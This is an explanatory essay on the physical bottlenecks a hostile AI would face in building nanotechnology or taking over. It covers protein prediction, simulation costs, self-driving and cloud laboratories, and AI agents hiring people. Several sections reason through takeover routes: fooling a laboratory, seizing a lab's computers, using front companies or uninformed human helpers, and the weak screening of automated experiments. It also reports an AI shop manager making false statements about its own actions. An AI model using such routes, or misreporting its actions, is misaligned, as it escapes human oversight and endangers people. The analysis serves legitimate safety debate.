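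### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids should in theory completely determine the protein's folded shape. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein has 10^300 possible shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

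Some proteins nevertheless fold within milliseconds, so they can't be trying every arrangement either. Natural proteins are also easier to predict than random chains of amino acids, which usually end up as sticky clumps. Evolution has favored the rare chains that fold the same way nearly every time, often with help from other proteins. A prediction method that works only on natural proteins is still very useful.

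AlphaFold 2 is a method of this kind. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), it compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they probably sit next to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues into a three-dimensional structure and estimates how reliable each part is.

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Training took a few weeks, but measuring a single structure can take years of trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars. If each one took one person only a year on average, the training data would represent 170,000 person-years of work.

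DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct positions. The organisers regard about 90 as competitive with laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. "In some sense the problem is solved," John Moult, one of the contest's founders, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

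Later checks found more errors than that score suggests. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, compared 102 predictions with X-ray data, including the positions of side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and do much of a protein's chemistry. Where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 20 per cent of side chains differed from the laboratory's model, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the data. When they compared two different crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent, so the natural flexibility of proteins explains only part of the disagreement. Even among the amino acids AlphaFold was most confident about, one in ten was out of place by more than 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than a bond between two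 carbon atoms.

AlphaFold 2 also left out most of a protein's surroundings, including any small molecules attached to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can model many of these. The remaining errors are often minor for a biologist who wants to know roughly what a protein looks like, but they matter much more to someone designing a machine whose parts must fit together and react.

So far AlphaFold has mostly sped up experiments. X-ray crystallography, the most common way of measuring a protein's shape, records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses the phase of the waves, meaning where each is in its cycle. Researchers can recover the phase if they already have a good guess at the shape. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked as that guess after every known structure had failed, though the laboratory still has to grow the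 crystal.

Yudkowsky argues that the objections people now raise to designing nanotechnology by computer would also have ruled out AlphaFold. He had thought protein folding was the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold, which is much weaker than a superintelligence, then solved it for most natural proteins.

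He is right about arguments that rest only on how hard the exact calculation is. But AlphaFold 2 learned from 170,000 known protein structures, and nobody has an archive of working assemblers to learn from. A better system might need far fewer examples. Researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 found that it could reach high accuracy with a tiny fraction of the usual training set, but even that is more examples than anyone has for assemblers.

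### Designing proteins that work

Both the mail-order scenario and Drexler's original route to assemblers require protein design, the reverse of prediction. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, a post in Drexler's newsletter, describes protein design as "remarkably difficult" until AlphaFold and newer programs called diffusion models removed the obstacle. Diffusion models generate new structures by refining random noise step by step.

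The obstacle has largely gone for some tasks, including the common one of designing a protein that binds to a chosen target. Google DeepMind tested its design program AlphaProteo on eight targets in 2024. For seven of them, between 9 and 88 per cent of the designs bound to the target in laboratory tests. None did for the eighth, a protein involved in rheumatoid arthritis. BindCraft, a free program, had success rates of 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target, according to its developers' 2025 paper in Nature.

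Antibodies are harder to design, because they bind their targets with flexible loops. Chai Discovery, an American company, announced in 2025 that 16 per cent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model had bound their targets, and that at least one design had worked for half of the 52 targets it tried. Researchers used to screen thousands of candidates or more to find one that worked, so this greatly reduces laboratory work. But in each case the developers learned which designs worked by making and testing them.

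A molecular machine needs parts that also release what they bind, move, and speed up the right reaction at the right moment. Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the problem of designing a protein to perform a specified chemical function in water. He says this is why nobody has general-purpose nanotechnology that works in water.

Failure becomes more likely as the number of parts grows. Suppose the machine in the beaker needs 20 kinds of protein, and each design has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If the AI orders one design for each part, the chance that all 20 work is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The AI could instead order five versions of each part and have the helper mix them all together. The chance that at least one version of a given part works is then about 97 per cent, and the chance of having all 20 parts rises to 53 per cent.

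That is a very large improvement for ordering slightly more proteins, and it shows how a good plan can replace many rounds of testing. The plan works only if the failed versions don't interfere with the working ones, which seems unlikely with about a hundred kinds of protein in one beaker, many of them misfolded and sticky.

### What accurate simulation costs

An AI without enough examples to learn from could try to calculate the answer from the laws of physics. titotal, a computational physicist, argues that this fails in practice because using those laws may take more computing power than anyone will ever have, even though an AI can read all the relevant ones on Wikipedia.

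The Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, is the law that matters most here. Every electron affects every other, so a program can't calculate them one at a time. An exact description of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction needs about K^(3N) numbers. For the 28 electrons in titotal's example of a salt crystal, with ten points in each direction, that is 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

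Physicists therefore use approximations. A simple one, LDA, treats the electrons as if they were spread evenly. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take a thousand times as long. Another method, GW, represents the electrons' effects on one another more accurately, but its computing time grows with the fourth power. titotal estimates the computing times on a computer with 128 processor cores, assuming that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and ignoring other differences between the methods.

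| Electrons | LDA (cost grows as N³) | GW (cost grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Insulin, a small protein, has about 2,200 outer electrons. By the same rough rule, calculating a single frozen arrangement of its atoms would take about eight days with LDA and nearly fifty years with GW. A thousand times more computing power would allow only ten times as many electrons with LDA and fewer than six times as many with GW.

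Even methods that need much more computing time aren't exact. titotal gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, among other things. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW was much closer but was still off by 8 per cent for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

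These figures are a serious problem for the idea of an AI simulating a whole nanofactory atom by atom, but less so if the AI can find a way around the calculation, as AlphaFold 2 does by predicting protein structures without solving the Schrödinger equation. One of titotal's readers pointed this out, and titotal replied that machine learning might do something similar for band gaps, though it didn't look likely at the time. Most such programs learned from the results of approximate calculations, so they were faster than those calculations but no more accurate.

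A designer also doesn't need to simulate everything at the same level of detail. Chip engineers model the flow of charge inside a single transistor in detail, then treat the transistor as a component with known behaviour when they design the circuit. An AI could do the same with molecular parts. If it made the parts stiff and ran them slowly, so that their chemical bonds neither broke nor formed, it could use methods that treat bonds as springs and need much less computation. The reactions that make the parts would still need the more computationally intensive methods.

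### Missing information

Faster computers can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. All of titotal's band-gap calculations are for perfect crystals. The band gap of a real piece of silicon also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which somebody has to measure. In another of titotal's examples, an AI has to guess a password and finds a note saying that the password is the name of the user's first cat. The cat's previous owners had named it, so studying the user would reveal almost nothing about the name.

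Many real projects fail for similar reasons, as Moriarty's team did when its microscope tips would not stay sharp on diamond.

A second sceptic, writing about nanobots, considered the objection that engineers often build complicated machines that work first time. An experienced engineer can send a factory the plans for a new circuit board and get back one that works, because other people have already tested every chip on it and published how each one behaves. No such parts exist for dry nanomachines. The sceptic concluded that an AI would need excellent laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed, and that people could probably delay this step by years if they wanted to.

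titotal went through Yudkowsky's newer version of the mail-order plan and asked which steps an AI could complete in its first few tries with almost no experiments. Fooling the laboratory looked feasible. Designing the first nanofactory did not, since the AI would have to predict how the proteins interact as well as how they fold. titotal put the chance that at least one step would need substantial experiments above 99 per cent. That figure is a personal guess, and titotal doesn't claim that it rules out a takeover. But experiments would stretch a plan of days into a much longer one, and each would be another chance for someone to notice.

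### Fewer, faster and better tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very intelligent AI would sometimes have to wait for results. They argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that better thinking also reduces the waiting. An AI might realise that old data already contains the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It could also test several things in one experiment and untangle the messy data afterwards, which makes sense when laboratory time is scarcer than thinking time.

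An AI could sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this with early GPS satellites, which could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction for relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers release unfinished code because they can easily fix mistakes later, while engineers who build a probe check everything in advance and include as many instruments as they can. People evidently think more per test when tests are expensive, and an AI could take this much further.

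Their best historical example is Einstein. He first predicted that the Sun would bend starlight eight years before astronomers measured it during an eclipse in 1919. His first figure was only half the correct value, but he corrected it by further reasoning before anyone had measured the effect. His finished theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, so a careful reader had good reason to believe it before the eclipse.

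The example shows how much a great thinker can learn from a few observations. But planets are unusually good subjects for this, with three advantages that a beaker of new proteins lacks. They move through almost empty space, a few numbers describe their orbits, and astronomers had recorded them for centuries.

The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a case of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them, is harder to interpret. The planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after improved methods had mapped most of the genome in the final two years. Those two years show how much faster an experiment can become, but the whole project still took thirteen years because the improved methods weren't available at the start. An AI could presumably have invented them sooner, but it would have had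 to build and test the machines.

### How much waiting remains

Both sides can use Amdahl's law. With s for the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the physical world, and k for how many times faster the thinking becomes, it reads

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, and replacing the horse with a car ten times faster makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster.

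In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they estimate that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If a fifth of a project is waiting, the gain is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10,000) ≈ 4.998

or just under 5. A ten-year project would take two years and seven hours, so thinking even faster could save at most another seven hours. The table shows how long the same ten-year project would take with different amounts of waiting.

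| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 5% | 17 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 13 months | 73 days | 37 days |
| 0% | 12 months | 37 days | 9 hours |

Sceptics tend to assume that the waiting time won't change, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to cut it. If better planning reduced the two years of waiting in the example to about ten weeks, the gain would rise from 5 to nearly 50. They therefore disagree about how far s can fall, which nobody has measured for the technologies that matter in takeover scenarios. In July 2026, Epoch AI could name only one public study of what AIs with plenty of labour could do with a specific technology, and it was about energy.

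Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else may be holding it back. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists include the speed of cells and machines, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects clever AIs to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around physical laws.

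He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. If AI thinks 100 times faster than people, the top of the range he assumes, the formula gives a tenfold gain when s is about 9 per cent.

Amodei has a good reason for thinking that intelligence matters so much. CRISPR, now the standard tool for editing genes, comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way, mostly because no one had thought of it. Amodei thinks hundreds of similar discoveries may be possible once someone makes the connection.

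He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average pace is about the same, but a single year leaves less time for experiments that have to follow one another. Given ten years, millions of AIs could run a huge number of projects side by side. In one year, each project has time for only a few rounds of experiments, however many others are under way. A takeover plan is closer to one of these projects than to the whole of biology, so the length of its longest chain of experiments matters more than the total amount of research an AI can do.

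### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

In mathematics, s is close to zero, so faster and better thinking speeds up almost all of the work. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed another case in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), in which the AI model Fable helped refute a long-standing conjecture in algebra with a counterexample that Tao called extremely quick to verify. Neither result required a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a suitable language.

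In medicine, computation has not replaced clinical trials. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last large trial before a regulator decides whether to approve a drug. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if all went well. A better AI might have found the molecule sooner, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients' lungs deteriorate more slowly.

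Part of that wait could shrink. Amodei points out that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The process moves faster when a treatment works very well, as when regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. He thinks even that was too slow and that two months might have been enough.

The rentosertib timetable overstates the delay a hostile AI would face, because the AI wouldn't need a regulator's approval. It would still have to wait for cells, chemicals or people to react to whatever it was testing, and it would need access to a laboratory and some way to handle the samples.

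## Laboratories run by AI

An AI could use a self-driving laboratory to test its ideas. Software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next round. Such laboratories already run overnight unattended, but people still stock and repair them and check much of their output.

### How the cycle works

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small, harmless example in which a robot mixes dyes to match a target colour. The AI proposes an amount of each dye. Software translates this recipe into machine instructions, such as which container to draw from, how much to take and where to put it. The robot dispenses the liquids, and an instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs at each wavelength. The AI then compares the measurements with the target and proposes another mixture.

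The researchers ran six campaigns of 48 rounds each in a total of just over 24 hours, or about five minutes a round, and nobody intervened. A large language model reached the target in fewer rounds than a standard statistical program for choosing experiments.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false sentence is merely undesirable, but a wrong command to laboratory machines can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put someone in danger. Designers therefore often add a program that checks each proposed experiment before the machines receive it.

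In a cloud laboratory, by contrast, customers order experiments over the internet, and a company carries them out with its own machines and staff. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, recently opened one. A scientist submits an experiment, accepts a cost estimate and waits for the data, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The customer decides what to test next, while Ginkgo's staff still prepare the materials and load the machines. If the customer is an AI that reads the results and orders the next round, the AI and the cloud laboratory together form a self-driving laboratory, with the cloud laboratory handling the physical work.

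### Berkeley's A-Lab and the dispute over its results

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its first long run, which lasted 17 days.

The researchers began with a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. A program trained on published papers proposed up to five recipes for each compound by analogy with similar materials, and another program chose the temperature. A robotic station weighed and mixed the powders. A second robot arm put them into one of four furnaces, and after they cooled, a third took them to be ground up and X-rayed. Software used the X-ray pattern to estimate what the furnace had produced. If the target made up less than half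 of the sample, another program suggested a new recipe based on the failed result and on reaction energies obtained from calculations.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. It recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed. It could then skip any recipe that would only lead to intermediate products it had already recorded, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent. This learning improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had failed completely at first. But most of the successes came from the initial recipes based on published work.

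The A-Lab team originally reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised objections on social media, then analyzed the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

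One of their objections was that the calculations behind the predictions gave every atom in a crystal a fixed place, although in many real crystals two elements share the same set of places at random. A predicted compound can therefore seem new when it is only an ordered version of a known, disordered one. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two thirds of the claimed successes. They also found that the software had often misinterpreted the X-ray patterns, for example by mistaking a mixture of known compounds for the target. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that this part of the analysis was "very beginner, completely novice human level".

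Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment but a weak one of the claim to have found new materials, because that claim depended on the analysis being right.

Nature eventually published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, for a success rate of 36 out of 57 targets, or 63 per cent. They also changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials".

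The critics were largely right about novelty. The new analysis supports the A-Lab's identifications in most cases, partly because it counts a disordered version of a target as a success. The machines had handled powders for 17 days, which is difficult, but the weakest step was identifying what they had made. An AI that misidentified its samples in this way would plan each new round of experiments using incorrect results from the previous one.

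But this is mainly a software problem, and companies are working on it. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, later founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model for reading X-ray patterns, trained on data from its own laboratory. Neon outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic Labs' own benchmark, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

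### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo published a larger experiment in February 2026. They connected GPT-5, a language model released the previous August, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply.

The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. Staff break bacteria open and collect the contents, called the lysate. They add DNA carrying the instructions for the protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a cheap mixture takes many tests. The protein in this case was harmless and glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

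Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 different mixtures plus samples for comparison. A checking program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't run. Ginkgo's machines then filled the wells, kept most plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Each instrument has its own cart and robot arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. GPT-5 then received the results, recorded its observations in notebook entries, and designed the next plates.

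GPT-5 designed 480 plates over six months and six rounds. The laboratory ran more than 580 plates in the whole project and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published result of $698. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, made the lysate, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the carts. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, the staff tested and adjusted the stock solutions by hand. This cut the typical variation to 17 per cent, from over 40 per cent on some early plates. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the lysate after the third round.

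The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Better DNA and lysate arrived at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

The record came from small tubes that people filled by hand. The $422 mixture produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in these tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plates. Another mixture cost only $8 more per gram in tubes and produced more than twice as much protein as the $422 mixture in the plates, so an AI that could use only the plates would have picked a different mixture as the best.

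On the other hand, GPT-5 designed experiments reliably. Only two of its 480 plates had serious flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only two sugars, so the plate made no protein. GPT-5 also suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it had seen the paper reporting that record. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said the "really wild moment" was reading the model's first notebook entry (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*).

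The results carried over only partly to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve more and detected nine with a sensitive test, but only six with a standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists this among the study's limitations and says the work still needed experienced operators. The best models of December 2026 are far stronger than GPT-5 and would probably plan the rounds better, but someone would still have to make the lysate.

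### Forty rounds take four months

Suppose an experiment takes three days from start to finish, and each round depends on the results of the one before. Forty rounds then take

40 × 3 days = 120 days

or about four months. A laboratory that tests 10,000 samples a round instead of 100 will collect a hundred times as much data, but it will still finish forty rounds on the same day. To cut this serial time, the laboratory has to shorten each round or need fewer of them.

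The length of a round varies enormously from one kind of experiment to another, as the table shows.

| Experiment | One round | Forty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing dyes | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Cell-free proteins, counting only the 20-hour incubation | 20 hours | 33 days |
| The three-day example | 3 days | 4 months |
| Cell-free proteins, at the actual pace of the last three rounds | about 20 days | 2.2 years |

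The two protein rows are far apart because the chemistry took up very little of the project's time. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3 per cent of the six months. If everything else had taken no time, the project would have gone about 36 times faster.

Much of that other time went on physical work. The first round alone used 146 plates, and the staff had to prepare materials, fix the stock solutions and wait for new ingredients. Other customers were using the same machines, so some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More equipment and better organisation could remove a lot of this delay, but faster thinking alone would remove much less because GPT-5 was already choosing the experiments.

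Testing more samples at once can also reduce the number of rounds, if the experimenter can list the possibilities in advance. Imagine a machine with a million heat settings and a reaction that works only above one of them. Nine samples at evenly spaced settings divide the range into ten parts and show which part contains the threshold. Six rounds of this find the exact setting, which takes 18 days at three days a round. With 999 samples, each round divides the range into a thousand parts, and the search takes two rounds, or six days. In general, finding one of N settings with m samples a round takes

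log N / log(m + 1)

rounds, rounded up. In this example, 111 times as many samples make the search only three times faster. The extra samples don't help at all when a round needs something that the previous round has to produce, such as a new compound whose reactions the chemist wants to study.

Automation mainly speeds up the tasks people used to do between waiting periods, such as planning the next batch, measuring out liquids, carrying samples and analysing data. It also lets work continue at night and at weekends. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now completes its cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

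But using robots doesn't speed up a slow reaction. The A-Lab kept its samples in the furnace for only four hours, and many came out impure, probably because the reactions hadn't finished. Slow reactions also explain 11 of the 17 clear failures. The researchers later ground up some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets. Some waits can be shortened. Ginkgo incubated some plates for six hours with shaking and others for twenty hours without it, depending on which incubator was free.

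### High output, narrow range

Since then, some laboratories have reached much higher output. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. Its robots treat cells in plates of 1,536 wells and photograph them through microscopes, and an AI system analyses the images. These experiments are very different from the A-Lab's, which involve baking powders, but at that rate Recursion could run 353 of them, one for each of the A-Lab's recipes, in about a minute and a half.

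The A-Lab has also grown. *The Precursor Genome* presents 1,035 reactions that the lab ran autonomously, each between two of 46 starting materials. That is the number of possible pairs among 46 materials (46 × 45 / 2), so the robots seem to have tried every pair. A human chemist would find this tedious, and a complete record of successes and failures would be very useful for training a future AI.

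These laboratories do one kind of work in large volume. The A-Lab handles powders that are stable in air, and Recursion photographs cells. Periodic's first laboratory is also built around powders, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Ginkgo's system is more flexible because it can run more than 100 pieces of equipment and staff can rearrange the carts. But in the protein experiment, GPT-5 could only vary the ingredients within a procedure that people had written.

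*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory can be very well connected to software and still be "mechanically narrow". It also describes a 2025 study in which AI models that were good at answering questions about a field were not reliably good at laboratory work in it.

Small physical problems can stop an automated laboratory. *LabEvolver* (2026) notes that existing systems typically need rigid layouts, with everything in its expected place. If someone moves a rack by a few centimetres, the arm may reach for a tube that isn't there. When a rack jams or a powder runs out in the A-Lab at night, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

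*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of rescue with three staged faults: a robot that had stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a vial that had fallen over. Volunteers had to fix the faults from a workstation, using a camera on the robot's wrist and a knob that steered the arm. The researchers designed the fallen vial to be the hardest, because the operator has to tilt the arm and move it in every direction it allows.

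With remote rescue, the person who fixes a fault need not be in the building. An AI could in principle take over the controls itself if it were good enough at steering a robot arm, which is a general robotics problem. A remote operator can refill an empty bottle only if a robot can reach both the bottle and the supplies.

### What an AI acting without permission could use

Few such laboratories exist. Scientific American calls the A-Lab "one of a few sites" of its kind. Wu and colleagues describe a five-level scale of autonomy, similar to the one for self-driving cars, and give five examples of platforms that have reached the fourth level, where people rarely need to intervene.

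The number is growing, however, and governments are paying for part of the growth. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. The University of Nottingham has built a self-driving laboratory for materials, Attwood (2026) reported in November in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, is leading a project to put more research equipment under AI control, according to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026). A larger federal programme, the Genesis Mission, plans to connect leading AI models to automated facilities across the country. People may therefore give many AIs access to a laboratory in future.

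What they could do with that access depends partly on whether a person has to approve each experiment. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as the dividing line between levels of autonomy. A system can be above the line if people only watch it and can stop it, but not if they must approve every routine run. AutoLabs, a program from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot, is below the line. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it still needs an expert in the loop. Approval slows research, so laboratories that compete on speed will be tempted to drop it.

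Automatic checks are no substitute for that person. The program that screened GPT-5's designs checked volumes, plate layouts and available ingredients. These checks showed whether the machines could run an experiment, but not whether anyone should. Erwin Gianchandani of the US National Science Foundation and his team are trying to set common rules for a national network of cloud laboratories. The rules that Scientific American lists cover hardware, software and data, but not who may order which experiments.

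For now, much of the screening happens because people are involved in the work anyway. At Ginkgo, one person writes the protocol and another prepares the chemicals and puts them on the cart, so several trained scientists see an odd request. Many companies that make DNA to order also check their customers and compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms. As laboratories automate more of their work, they will lose some of the protection their staff provide unless they deliberately replace it.

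Supplies are a harder limit to overcome. GPT-5 proposed various enzymes to lower the cost of the protein, but the team couldn't buy most of them and left those out. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. An AI that seized control of such a laboratory's computers could use the supplies already on the carts, probably for a few days, until something ran out or jammed. After that, it would need deliveries and people to unpack them.

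The alternative is for an AI to build its own laboratory, which Kokotajlo expected to be quicker than titotal did. Existing laboratories give some support to both views. Carts, robot arms and measuring instruments are commercial products, and a small system can be cheap. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies the microbes in cows' stomachs with a system that cost $1 million and needs one engineer and one microbiologist. But the A-Lab's builders often couldn't buy what they needed, and once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button. Graduate students still get woken up to deal with problems at the A-Lab after three years of operation.

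## People, power and chips: what an AI could get done by hired hands and what it would still need

People can do a wider range of physical tasks than any machine available today, and an AI can hire them over the internet for work that laboratory machines can't do. Several AIs have done this openly in 2026, with their developers' permission.

### AIs as employers

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has put AI agents in charge of two small businesses. For the first, it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Luna manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

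The other business is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, has run since mid-April. To hire a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). It also arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The baristas get their instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

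Mona has been much worse at running the café than at setting it up. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it forgot to order bread. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) repeats Andon's account that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

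In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Business was still poor in November. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

Luna's shop hadn't made a profit by August either. One of its workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements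 about its own actions and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Most of these failures look temporary. Andon's Hanna Petersson blames Mona's strange orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. Better memory would help with that. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026.

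A hostile AI would find it harder to replace what Andon provides. Andon signed the lease, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so nobody had to trust an unknown program for their wages. An AI acting without permission would need a front company or a human ally. Andon's baristas also know what a café is for, so they could warn Mona about the eggs. A helper mixing unlabelled vials couldn't catch a mistake like that, so an AI that kept its workers ignorant would lose much of the good sense that makes people useful.

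### Errands for hire

AI agents can hire people for single errands on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets them make bookings through a software interface. Semafor lists advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

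Plenty of people are willing to do such work. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* quotes WIRED figures showing that more than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February, compared with about 11,000 advertisements, or about 47 people for each job.

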